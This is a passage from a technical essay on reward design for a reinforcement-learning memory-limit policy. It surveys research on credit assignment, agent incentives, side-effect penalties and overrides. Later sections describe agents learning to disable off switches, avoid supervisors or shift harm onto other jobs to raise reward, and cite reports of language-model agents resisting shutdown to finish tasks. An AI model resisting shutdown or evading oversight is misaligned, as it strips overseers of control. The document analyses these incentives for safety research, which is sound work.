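*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) develops a more formal version of this staged approach for mobile networks. The method first collects data without changing the system. It combines the data with a diagram of which variables affect which to estimate which settings are probably safe. It then experiments within that set, choosing the settings that offer the most information relative to the burden of testing them, and enlarges the set as results come in.

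In a simple simulation of servers with a limit on response time, the method made about 6 unsafe changes before its estimate settled. Two standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning made more than 60,000 each, although their task was harder because the policy also had to use few resources. When the load and the system's behaviour changed over time, the method made about 20 unsafe changes and identified a much smaller safe region.

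Hammar and colleagues also ran their method on a working 5G test network, after 168 hours of passive monitoring. For steering traffic between cells, starting with the initial estimate cut the number of unsafe changes roughly tenfold compared with starting without it. The estimate made little difference for allocating processors, where the monitoring data covered only allocations of 0.6 to 1.0 cores and the experiment allowed 0.3 to 3.

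These results show that passive data can make later experiments safer, but they barely test whether the method corrects bias. In the simulation, the settings varied independently of the load, so there was no bias from operators' habits to correct. The method also relies on a correct causal diagram, which for the 5G network had 220 variables and 367 links, and its guarantees hold only if the system's behaviour stays the same. A second learner would violate that condition, so the designer would have to keep repeating the experiments as that learner changed.

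## Which action is charged when the effect comes late

When a job is killed long after the policy set the limit that caused it, each interval in between adds more kills with other causes. These kills make the limit's effect harder to find, even if they are pure noise.

Suppose a tight limit still adds 2 percentage points of kills, but only in the tenth interval after the choice. To keep the sums simple, assume that all the other limits are loose, that kills in different intervals are independent, and that the job restarts after each one. A learner that adds up the penalties over the ten intervals finds an average of 1.00 kills after a loose limit and 1.02 after a tight one. The gap is the same 0.02 as before, but the scatter now comes from ten intervals instead of one. By the earlier formula, the learner needs

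n = 7.84 × (10 × 0.0900 + 9 × 0.0900 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 35,600 choices of each limit,

compared with 3,800 when the kill is immediate. If the designer knew that the delay was always exactly ten intervals, the learner could look at the tenth interval alone and would again need only 3,800. Real delays vary, so the window has to cover all the likely ones, and the cost rises in proportion to its length. A window of 100 intervals would need about 353,000 choices of each limit.

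### Short windows and discounts

Shortening the window or discounting later penalties reduces the noise, but either can change which limit looks better.

| Penalties counted | Apparent cost of the tight limit's kills | Net value of a tight limit | Better limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten intervals | 0.020 | −0.010 | Loose |
| The first five intervals | 0 | +0.010 | Tight |
| All ten, discounted by 0.9 per interval | 0.007 | +0.003 | Tight |
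| All ten, discounted by 0.99 per interval | 0.018 | −0.008 | Loose |

The five-interval window misses the effect. A discount of 0.9 shrinks the effect to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of its size, while the immediate memory savings count at almost full value. The policy therefore learns to choose the tight limit, and more data reinforces that choice. A discount of 0.99 is safe here but would lead to the wrong choice for delays of 69 intervals or more, which is a little over two minutes at VERA's two-second training pace.

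In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues explain why discounting has this effect. They rearrange the policy-gradient formula so that each reward reinforces every earlier action in proportion to γ raised to the number of steps between them. Discounting is then a rule of thumb for assigning credit, which assumes that actions closer to a reward are more likely to have caused it. Sometimes a discount reflects a real preference for earlier rewards, but that doesn't apply here, because the owner of a job loses the same work whether it dies now or in twenty seconds.

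Ignoring late effects can still be a worthwhile tradeoff, as it was for the difference reward in the wildfire benchmark, but a designer would need to measure the delay to know whether the same is true for memory limits.

A log of what killed each job solves only part of the problem. Suppose the policy now chooses each limit by coin toss. It needs about 38,400 choices of each limit if it counts every kill, and about 3,900 if it counts only kills at the job's own limit. The second figure is still ten times the 380 it needed when those kills were immediate. The log rules out background causes but doesn't show which of the last ten limits caused the kill, so the remaining noise comes from the policy's other choices.

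### Rewards with no record of their source

Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, study the problem in its barest form. A bandit problem is a learning problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among K actions with unknown average rewards, and no choice affects what the others are worth. In their version, each reward arrives after a random delay, and at the end of each round the player observes only the total that has arrived. If the action chosen in round l earns R(l) and its delay is τ(l), the player observes

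X(t) = Σ R(l), summed over the rounds l for which l + τ(l) = t.

The player doesn't learn how many rewards make up the total or which choices earned them. The same problem arises in online advertising when a sale comes some time after an advert and nobody can tell which showing led to it.

The theory measures the cost in regret, the reward lost while learning. With T rounds and an average delay of E[τ], the worst-case bounds are as follows, leaving out constant factors:

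| What the player observes | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Each reward at once | √(K·T·log T) |
| Each reward late, with the action that earned it | √(K·T·log T) + K·E[τ] |
| Only the total arriving in each round | √(K·T·log K) + K·E[τ] |

The delay adds a fixed amount that doesn't grow with T, and losing the labels adds essentially nothing more. The last bound requires the player to know the average delay and an upper limit on delays, and that limit can't be too large. If the player knows only the average, the delay term grows by a factor of log T.

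This result doesn't contradict the 35,600 choices, because the player has a remedy that the coin-tossing policy lacks. Pike-Burke and colleagues have the player repeat one action for a long stretch, so that most of the reward that arrives during the stretch comes from that action. After trying each action this way, the player drops any whose average reward is clearly below the best, then repeats the process with longer stretches and a stricter test. Between rounds, the player ignores all rewards during a bridge period so that late ones don't affect the next comparison.

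The memory policy could hold each limit for 100 intervals and discard the first ten. The other 90 would then reflect the limit in force, and about 4,200 intervals under each limit would be enough. Pike-Burke and colleagues describe the problem as "hopeless" without further information for a learner that has only a record of someone else's actions.

In simulations with two actions that were rewarded 50% and 60% of the time, the regret of a player without the labels settled at a constant multiple of the regret of a player that saw them. That multiple was greater than one, so losing the labels increased regret in practice.

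Every reward in this model comes from the player's own choices. The model could treat a steady rate of background kills as extra noise, but not a rate that drifts over hours. If the machine were busy during a stretch with a tight limit, the learner would attribute the crowding to the limit. Longer stretches make the effects of neighbouring choices easier to separate but leave fewer independent comparisons, as with the switchback experiments in the previous section.

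### Moving credit back to the action

Policies that respond to each situation can't hold one action for a hundred steps. As an alternative, researchers developed several methods between 2019 and 2023 to estimate which earlier action led to a reward.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, summarise one of the earliest, RUDDER. It trains a neural network to predict an episode's total reward from the steps so far. The credit for step t is the change in the prediction once that step is known:

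credit(t) = g(steps 0 to t) − g(steps 0 to t−1).

These changes add up to the final prediction minus the initial one, so RUDDER redistributes the return over the episode. In the memory example, a well-trained network would lower its prediction by 0.02 as soon as the policy chose a tight limit, without waiting ten intervals for the kill. But if a burst of background pressure made a kill almost certain, the prediction would fall by about 0.9 in that interval, and RUDDER would charge that drop to whatever limit the policy had just set, even though the policy didn't cause the burst.

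Hindsight credit assignment, also from 2019, starts from the outcome and looks back. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, explains that it estimates how likely each action was, given a state that came later. It then credits the action according to the ratio

P(a | s, s′) / π(a | s),

where s is the situation at the time, s′ is the later state and π(a | s) is the policy's ordinary probability of choosing a. If the policy chooses a tight limit 20% of the time, but 30% of the visits to some later state follow a tight limit, the ratio is 1.5. The method can also update actions that the policy didn't take, because it has a ratio for each of them.

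A detailed later state often contains traces of everything that came before. If the state includes the job's recent limits, it shows exactly which limit the policy chose. The method then credits that choice with every later reward, including rewards it did not affect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method is no better than the basic policy gradient.

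Their own method from 2023, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward instead of the state. The contribution of action a to a later rewarding outcome u is

w(s, a, u) = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1.

A positive value means the action makes the outcome more likely than the policy's usual behaviour does, and zero means it makes no difference. The learner multiplies each later reward by this number instead of by a discount.

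Suppose the memory policy chooses a tight limit with a constant probability of 20%. Of the choices made one to ten intervals before a kill, 20.3% are tight, so w for a tight limit is only 0.015. Averaged over all the kills, this gives the correct gap of 0.02, but the learner must first distinguish 20.3% from 20%. That takes over 100,000 pairings of a choice with a later kill, so the formula needs no less data than a direct count. If the learner can distinguish kills at the job's limit from background kills, 28% of the choices before limit kills are tight, and w rises to 0.40. For background kills w is exactly zero, so they add no noise.

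Meulemans and colleagues tested this distinction. In their task, an agent could pick up a key at the first step, then passed apples with random rewards, and finally reached a door that opened only with the key. As the distance to the door grew to 100 steps, other methods collected the treasure behind it less and less often, while COCOA's performance stayed fairly stable. But when the treasure gave the same reward as one of the apples, the version of COCOA that identified outcomes by their reward did noticeably worse, while a version that learned to recognise the objects themselves still performed well. Every kill gives the memory policy the same penalty of 1, whatever its cause, so training it would require the second version and an observation that distinguishes the two kinds of kill.

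Both hindsight methods also need data from the current policy, because P(a | s, u) changes whenever the policy does. Schubert found that the hindsight estimate lagged behind the policy during training, and that adding episodes from a different policy could make the estimate worse. Old operators' logs would therefore be a poor source of data.

### Subtracting luck without subtracting the action

Another approach leaves the reward where it is and uses later information to account for luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. With a baseline that predicts a 50% chance of winning, the victory would count as evidence that Alice had played well. A baseline that includes Megan's skill, as revealed during the game, predicts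 a win, so Alice's mistakes get almost no credit.

The update for an action is proportional to

G − V(s, Φ),

where G is the return, Φ is a summary of what happened later, and V is the average return for that situation and summary. This extends the baseline of Mao and colleagues, which uses a recorded sequence of outside events. Here a network learns for itself what to put in the summary.

The method is unbiased if Φ carries no information about the action beyond what the situation already gives:

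P(a | s, Φ) = π(a | s).

Under this condition, the difference between G and its baseline also varies no more than it would with an ordinary baseline. Mesnard and colleagues enforce the condition by training a separate network to predict the action from Φ and penalizing Φ whenever the network's predictions are better than the policy's probabilities.

Including the log entry that the job died at its own limit in Φ would violate the condition. Only a tight limit can cause such a death, so the entry reveals the action. The baseline for such a death is −1 and the return is also −1, so the difference is 0 and the policy is never penalized for the kills it causes. Mesnard and colleagues call this "learned helplessness", since the learner attributes everything to chance.

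In a noisy bandit test, increasing the noise badly hurt the ordinary policy gradient but hardly affected the new method. With very little noise, the new method did worse because the summary still leaked some information about the action. Another test used a version of the key-and-door task in which every apple in an episode was worth either 1 or 10. An ordinary learner needed around three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, and the new method learned much faster. When apples were always worth 1, both solved the task.

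As the delay after a choice grows, less of the record is safe to subtract, because the choice may have affected more of it. An event in the same interval as the choice may be unrelated to it, but after ten intervals the choice may have affected the job's memory use, the machine's load and the scheduler's decisions.

### Skill and luck over a hundred steps

Li and colleagues use replays to divide credit among the actions in an episode by Shapley value. Their method records an episode, replaces a random set of its actions with fresh choices by the same policy, and replays it. The replay reuses the recorded outcome of a step whenever the situation and action match the record. The method then uses the Shapley weights to divide the difference between the original and replayed returns among the actions. They prove that these credits leave the average policy update unchanged.

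Their SkillLuck task has 100 steps with two possible actions at each. The first action selects a branch. On the skill branch, the last action earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward whatever the agent does afterwards. The best policy chooses the skill branch, which is worth about twice as much as the luck branch when the last action is right.

For a policy that acts at random, only the new method and the ordinary advantage (the return expected from an action minus the average for the situation) gave no credit to the last action on the luck branch. The other methods credited that action for the result of a coin toss. Only the new method gave the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. This second result counts against the other methods less than it seems to, because a policy whose last action is random earns 0.5 on average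 on either branch.

In training, which method did best depended on the noise in the rewards. Without noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one, though hindsight credit assignment failed because both branches end in the same observation. Li and colleagues then added independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over an episode, this adds up to a standard deviation of almost 30, while the branches differ by only about half a point. With this noise, the new method beat all the others.

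In a related task, only the first of 100 actions matters. With a noise level of 10, the new method succeeded in all of its runs, a basic policy gradient in about 58%, and PPO, a widely used training algorithm, in about 5%. The replay doubled the number of simulated steps in each of the new method's episodes, but the method still needed about half as many steps in total as PPO.

The method gains by reusing recorded noise, but it can't always do so. Li and colleagues assume that the chance outcomes of different actions in a step are independent, so the replay draws new noise whenever the situation or the action differs from the record. In SkillLuck, most actions change nothing, so the replay can reuse nearly all the noise. The method is much less suited to a delayed memory kill. For ten intervals after a tight limit, the machine is in a different state than it would be after a loose one, because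 the extra risk of a kill is still pending. The replay would redraw the background pressure in each of those intervals, and the background kills would no longer cancel.

Li and colleagues say that the assumption restricts only how one represents a task, not the task itself. That keeps the average update right but doesn't guarantee less noise. In their example of cancelling noise, the return is 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if the agent chooses well. The noise cancels only if the coin lands the same way under both actions, which the assumption rules out.

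The experiments trained policies only on small artificial tasks whose states fit in a table. Video games and simulated robots were left to future work. In a task where every step of a chain had to be right, the new method learned longer chains than the methods it was compared with, but used more simulation in total. There is good evidence that replay can separate skill from luck in a small, noisy task, but none yet that it can do so in anything like a working cluster.

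### When other controllers act during the delay

A simulator must include the other controllers to replay the effects of a memory limit. Suppose a tight limit frees memory, the scheduler fills it with new jobs over the next five intervals, and one of those jobs exhausts the machine's memory in the tenth. A simulator without the scheduler would show no effect from the limit. Simulating a scheduler is possible if its rules are available, but nobody has a program that reproduces an operator's decisions.

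The learned methods don't need a simulator, but they need a record that contains the right distinctions. The log would show this death as a background kill, so a version of COCOA that assumed the policy had no influence on such kills would assign no blame to the limit. A version that learned the contribution from data could detect the scheduler's reaction, but only after very many kills. Mesnard and colleagues' baseline must keep the new jobs out of its summary because they carry information about the limit. The network that checks for leaks may miss a connection this weak, and the policy would then get no blame for a kill it had helped to cause.

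Holding a limit for a long stretch works even if the learner doesn't observe the scheduler, as long as the scheduler reacts within the intervals that the learner discards. The comparison between limits then includes the scheduler's reaction, however it came about. The method shows which limit is better overall but not which decision within a stretch mattered, so it is better suited to choosing between two fixed rules than to training a policy that faces thousands of different situations.

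A designer may also shorten the delay by penalizing an earlier sign of trouble, as VERA's reward does with memory failures. The sign has to come from the mechanism the designer is worried about. Memory failures in the job itself would not show that the scheduler was about to crowd the machine.

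## Whether the policy learns to act on the other controllers

A policy that cannot kill jobs itself can still influence which job the operating system kills. When a Kubernetes machine runs out of memory, jobs using more than their guaranteed amount are at risk of being killed. Suppose the policy can raise its own job's guarantee far above what the job needs. The operating system then usually kills another job on the machine instead. In this example, background memory pressure kills the policy's job in 1% of intervals instead of 10%, but other jobs are killed in an additional 12% of intervals. Nine of those 12 percentage points are kills shifted from the policy's job, and the other three occur because the reserved memory sits idle. The reservation reduces the policy's reward by 0.01 per interval.

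| Charge | Loose limit | Large reservation | Better for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every kill of its own job | −0.10 | −0.02 | Reservation, by 0.08 |
| Every kill on the machine (leaving out the neighbours' usual deaths) | −0.10 | −0.14 | Loose, by 0.04 |
| Only kills at its job's own limit | 0 | −0.01 | Loose, by 0.01 |
| None | 0 | −0.01 | Loose, by 0.01 |

A policy penalized for every death of its own job learns to make the reservation, even though three more jobs die in every hundred intervals. It also learns this quickly, because by the earlier formula, telling a 10% death rate from a 1% rate takes about 100 intervals under each choice, compared with 3,800 to tell a tight limit from a loose one. The policy gains most by diverting the background kills, which also hide the effect of the limits.

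### Paths from the decision to the reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a way to look for such motives before training. The designer draws a diagram with a node for the policy's decision, a node for each reward and a node for everything in between, with arrows for direct effects. An instrumental control incentive on a variable X means that the policy can use X as a tool for gaining reward. Formally, for every optimal policy,

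E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here o is what the policy observes, U is the total reward, and U(X_d) is the total reward if X alone behaved as it would have under some other decision d. In the example, X is the operating system's choice of which job to kill. A policy that is penalized when its own job is killed makes the reservation, and its expected reward is −0.02. If the operating system chose as it does under a loose limit while the reservation stayed in place, the expected reward would be −0.10 − 0.01 = −0.11. The incentive exists because these two values differ.

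The designer can rule out an incentive without these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward. If the chain is broken before X, the decision can't change X, and if it is broken after X, changing X can't change the total reward. For any diagram that contains the chain, they show how to build a system with the incentive. Other systems with the same diagram may lack it, so the chain shows only that the incentive is possible.

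Penalising the policy in full when its own job dies creates a path from its reservation, through the operating system's choice of which job to kill, to the job's death and the penalty. Penalising it for every death on the machine leaves that path in place but reverses the motive, because diverting kills to neighbouring jobs now adds more to the penalty than it removes. The criterion counts both cases as incentives, so it doesn't distinguish a reason to protect the neighbours from a reason to sacrifice them.

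Charging a share can remove the path or keep it, depending on how the designer computes the share. A label that charges only for kills at the job's own limit takes the operating system's choice out of the reward. But it adds a path through the label, because the policy is charged 1 for a death at the limit and nothing for a death from a machine-wide shortage. The policy gains whenever it can turn the first kind of death into the second, for example by setting a limit so loose that the machine runs out of memory first. A difference reward that looks only at the policy's own job keeps the original path. It credits the reservation with the nine-point reduction in deaths, minus the charge for the memory, which gives the same 0.08 as under the full charge.

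Omitting the term removes only the paths that end in it. If the reward for saved memory counts free memory on the whole machine, the policy still gains when a neighbour dies.

The standard example in *Agent Incentives* is a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the program can increase its reward by making the user more predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. The program then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, provided that the model predicts what the user would have clicked if earlier posts hadn't influenced them. The equivalent for the memory policy is to penalize it for the kills that a fixed model of the operating system and scheduler predicts under ordinary conditions.

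The method needs a correct diagram, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is or account for side effects. A policy penalised only for kills at its own limit has no incentive to harm its neighbours, but it may still harm them, as the loose limit did in earlier examples.

### Scoring an action as if the other controller had not reacted

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the diagram into a training objective. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A user's political views are one example, and a performance measure that another agent relies on is another. The objective scores an action as if the delicate part Z had behaved as it would under a default action:

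score(a) = U(π, a, Z_ā).

Here a is the action the agent is considering, ā is the default, Z_ā is what the delicate part would have done under the default, and π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. Effects of a that don't pass through Z count in full.

If the default is a loose limit and Z is the operating system's choice, the reservation scores −0.10 − 0.01 = −0.11 and the loose limit scores −0.10. The policy therefore no longer gains by diverting kills, even though it is still penalized every time its own job dies.

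Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent scored as if the person stayed on the path takes the long way instead, because pushing gains it nothing. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. When a tenth of its actions were random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

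The objective removes the policy's incentive to influence the other controllers, but the policy can still influence them. In the version of the memory example where a tight limit adds only 0.5% of kills, the scheduler might fill the freed memory with new jobs and raise background kills from 10% to 13%. If the designer treats the scheduler as delicate, the objective ignores this reaction and scores the tight limit at −0.095, better than the loose limit's −0.10. The tight limit's true value is −0.125, which is worse. The policy therefore crowds the machine even though the objective doesn't reward crowding.

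Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Three versions of the objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. None stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. The approach makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also what they call stable, meaning that actions with no motive behind them are unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove that the delicate part is stable.

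The designer also has to estimate what the delicate part would have done. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or freezing that part at its current value. For effects that unfold over more than one step, the designer can't make this estimate from experiments on the real system without further assumptions, so the method works best where a good simulator exists.

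### Penalties for side effects

Both methods require the designer to know which part of the world to protect. A side-effect penalty is an attempt to do without that knowledge by charging the agent for changing anything much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward as

r − β·d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight. Much depends on the baseline, because it determines whose changes the agent pays for.

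The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but the agent is then penalized for every lasting change since the start, including changes other people made. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid version of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal, and touching the dish didn't get it there any faster. With the starting state as the baseline and a penalty sensitive to the size of the change, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. A memory policy with this penalty would have a similar reason to stop an operator from shutting down an old job.

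Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that motive, because the customer eats the dish in both cases. But it creates another, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact. It collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A memory policy rewarded for rescuing a job could likewise let the job die once it had the reward.

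A stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in just its latest step. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing it. But this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next comparison, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. To catch such effects, the training program simulates what follows the agent's action and what follows inaction, keeping the agent inactive from then on in both cases, and compares the results. These simulations, called rollouts, need a model of the environment that includes the other controllers.

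#### Measuring the change

Simply asking whether the agent could still return to the baseline makes a poor penalty, because breaking one vase then costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues use relative reachability instead. Let R(x; y) be the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states:

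d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

In a third test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner put many more states out of reach than pushing it sideways, so relative reachability led the agent to take the slightly longer, safer route. The simpler penalty failed with every baseline. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability passed all three tests.

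Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the change by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could still get on auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

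The agent's reward is the task reward minus λ times this penalty, after scaling. Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it penalizes the agent for gaining power as well as for losing it. This matters when somebody is about to switch the agent off, because avoiding shutdown increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it doesn't penalize that increase.

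Turner and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and tested each version in five small grids. Unlike an agent without a penalty, every penalised version avoided trapping a crate and bumping into a person. The other three grids tested whether the agent acted on processes or controls that were not its own.

| Version | Lets a pallet reach a worker | Leaves a rescued vase alone | Leaves its off switch alone |
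|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise, with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, without rollouts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same as the first, counting losses only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same as the first, starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Same as the first, do-nothing baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, do-nothing baseline | Yes | No | No |

The version without rollouts fails on the off switch because its penalty for disabling the switch is too small. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step in which the agent is switched on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now makes this reward worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing for one step makes it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch in the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would have made it 250.

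The results for the starting-state baseline are less consistent. In Krakovna and colleagues' version of the off-switch test, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used that baseline. Turner and colleagues' agent did so only when λ was greater than 1. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight of the penalty for each test, which may account for the difference.

These tests isolate each motive clearly, but their settings are very different from a cluster of machines. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and the planning agents in Turner and colleagues' comparison had perfect models of their grids.

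### A definition of interference

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, made the idea of interference precise. Take away the reward for the task and leave only the additional term. Let W(π) be the discounted total that policy π then earns from the starting state, and let π′ be a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The additional term creates an interference incentive if some policy π satisfies

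W(π) > W(π′).

In other words, the agent has a reason to depart from the default that has nothing to do with its task.

The test also works on the memory example, with saved memory as the task, the charge for kills as the additional term and a loose limit as the default. Charging for every death of the policy's own job gives the default a score of −0.10 and the reservation −0.01, so there is an interference incentive. Charging only for kills at the job's own limit gives the default 0, the highest possible score, so there is no such incentive.

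Penalizing the policy for every job killed on the machine removes the motive for the reservation but not for every kind of interference. If a tight limit makes the scheduler move neighbouring jobs away, background kills fall from 10% to 7%. The penalty for kills is then 0.09 under the tight limit, including the 2% it causes, compared with 0.10 under the default. This interference saves jobs, so a designer may welcome it, unless moving the neighbours harms them in ways the reward leaves out. The definition only identifies the motive, so the designer has to judge whether acting on it would be bad.

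The 2020 paper also proposes a term that passes the test. The term rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, as compared with an imaginary reference agent that followed the baseline policy. If the two agents would need n and n′ steps to reach a future goal, the reward for that goal is γ raised to the larger number. The agent loses reward by falling behind the reference agent and gains nothing by getting ahead of it, so no policy can earn more from this term than the baseline does.

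In the sushi restaurant, an agent rewarded for future tasks took the dish in every episode without the comparison and never with it. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the agent took the dish at a rate of 0.64 per episode without the comparison and 0.05 with it. The comparison didn't change the number of side effects in the other tests.

The proof covers only deterministic environments. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when this is going to happen, and should be careful with the vase the other 90% of the time. Comparing with the average outcome doesn't distinguish these cases. The baseline has to include the same random events as the real episode, as in a difference reward, and it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulator.

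The paper also reverses the earlier preference for the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent has to open a door to go to a shop, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default, so the agent has no incentive to go back and close it. A baseline of doing nothing from the start does give it that incentive. Closing the door is also offsetting, but the designer wants it. To prevent harmful offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is safe instead of once for the rescue. A memory policy that loosened a limit to get a job through a burst would need the same incentive to tighten it again before the machine ran out of memory.

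Every version depends on a sensible default. The 2018 paper gives the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the default is to do nothing, the car crashes, and spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty compared with that crash.

### When someone overrides the policy

Another controller may replace the policy's action instead of reacting to it. An operator might loosen a limit that the policy had tightened, or a supervisor might stop an agent. The policy could then learn to avoid situations where it is overridden. According to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), whether it learns this depends on the learning algorithm.

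A modified-action decision process extends the usual model of reinforcement learning with a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, this is the policy's probability of choosing a in s.

Suppose an agent can take an unsupervised route worth 5 or a supervised route. On the supervised route, its preferred action is worth 10, but the supervisor replaces it 90% of the time with one worth 2, so the average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learns the value of each action that takes effect and assumes that the agent will be free to take the best one next time. It therefore values the supervised route at 10, and the agent takes that route however often the supervisor steps in. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, values the supervised route at 2.8 if it estimates future value from the action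 that actually takes effect, so the agent avoids that route. If Sarsa uses the action the policy would have chosen instead, it ignores the overrides, as Q-learning does.

Langlois and Everitt prove these results for agents that store a separate value for each state and action, if training tries every combination often enough. They also tested such agents, along with evolution strategies, which keep whichever policies earn the most in total. In one grid world, the agent could disable an off switch. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions would then be random.

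| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, looking ahead with the chosen action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, looking ahead with the action that took effect | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

An algorithm that ignores overrides does not tamper with its off switch, but it also does not avoid damaging itself. In another test, a supervisor ran each policy in simulation before letting it act for real. Evolution strategies produced policies that behaved well in the simulation and exploited a flaw in the reward outside it. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor caught it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable for that reason, even though it received less reward.

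The designer can change this behaviour by choosing which action to record in the training data. If the data record the action that took effect, Q-learning ignores overrides. If they record the action the policy chose, Q-learning treats overrides as part of the environment, so the favourite action appears to be worth 2.8 and the policy learns to take the unsupervised route. A designer could therefore record the chosen action when self-inflicted damage changes it, and the action that took effect when a supervisor overrides the policy. This works as long as the change to an action depends only on the action chosen in that situation and not on the whole policy.

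For memory limits, this conflicts with the need for unbiased data. If operators override the policy when they have information it lacks, the limits that take effect are confounded with conditions on the machine, as in the old logs. Recording the policy's randomly chosen limit instead would keep the comparison fair, but would also teach the policy which situations lead to overrides.

None of the four algorithms in these tests is a policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods learn from the return, which is affected by overrides later in the episode, so they probably give a policy some incentive to avoid being overridden.

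### Tests on larger models

Recent studies have looked for similar behaviour in language models that use tools. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an evaluation from the same year in which some frontier models interfered with an explicit shutdown mechanism in their environment while trying to finish a task. *ShutdownMod* (2026) builds such tests by inserting a shutdown request into recorded runs of an agent. It reports that agents' stated reasons for not complying included prioritising the task.

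That reason fits the diagrams. If a model's reward in training depended on finishing tasks, a path would run from its actions through the shutdown mechanism to the reward. But a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its behaviour, and testing a finished model doesn't show which part of its training was responsible. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering*, which tests a small model that chooses between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios, similarly cautions that choosing "keep" doesn't show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. To connect the behaviour to a reward term, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without that term and compare how they treat the other controller.

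*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, points out that a model's output has no effect until a program executes it. Whether anyone can stop the system therefore depends partly on what that program may do and who controls its permissions. Similarly, the memory policy can divert kills to its neighbours only if the program that applies its decisions lets it raise its own job's guarantee. A fixed cap on the guarantee would prevent this, whatever the policy had learned from the reward.
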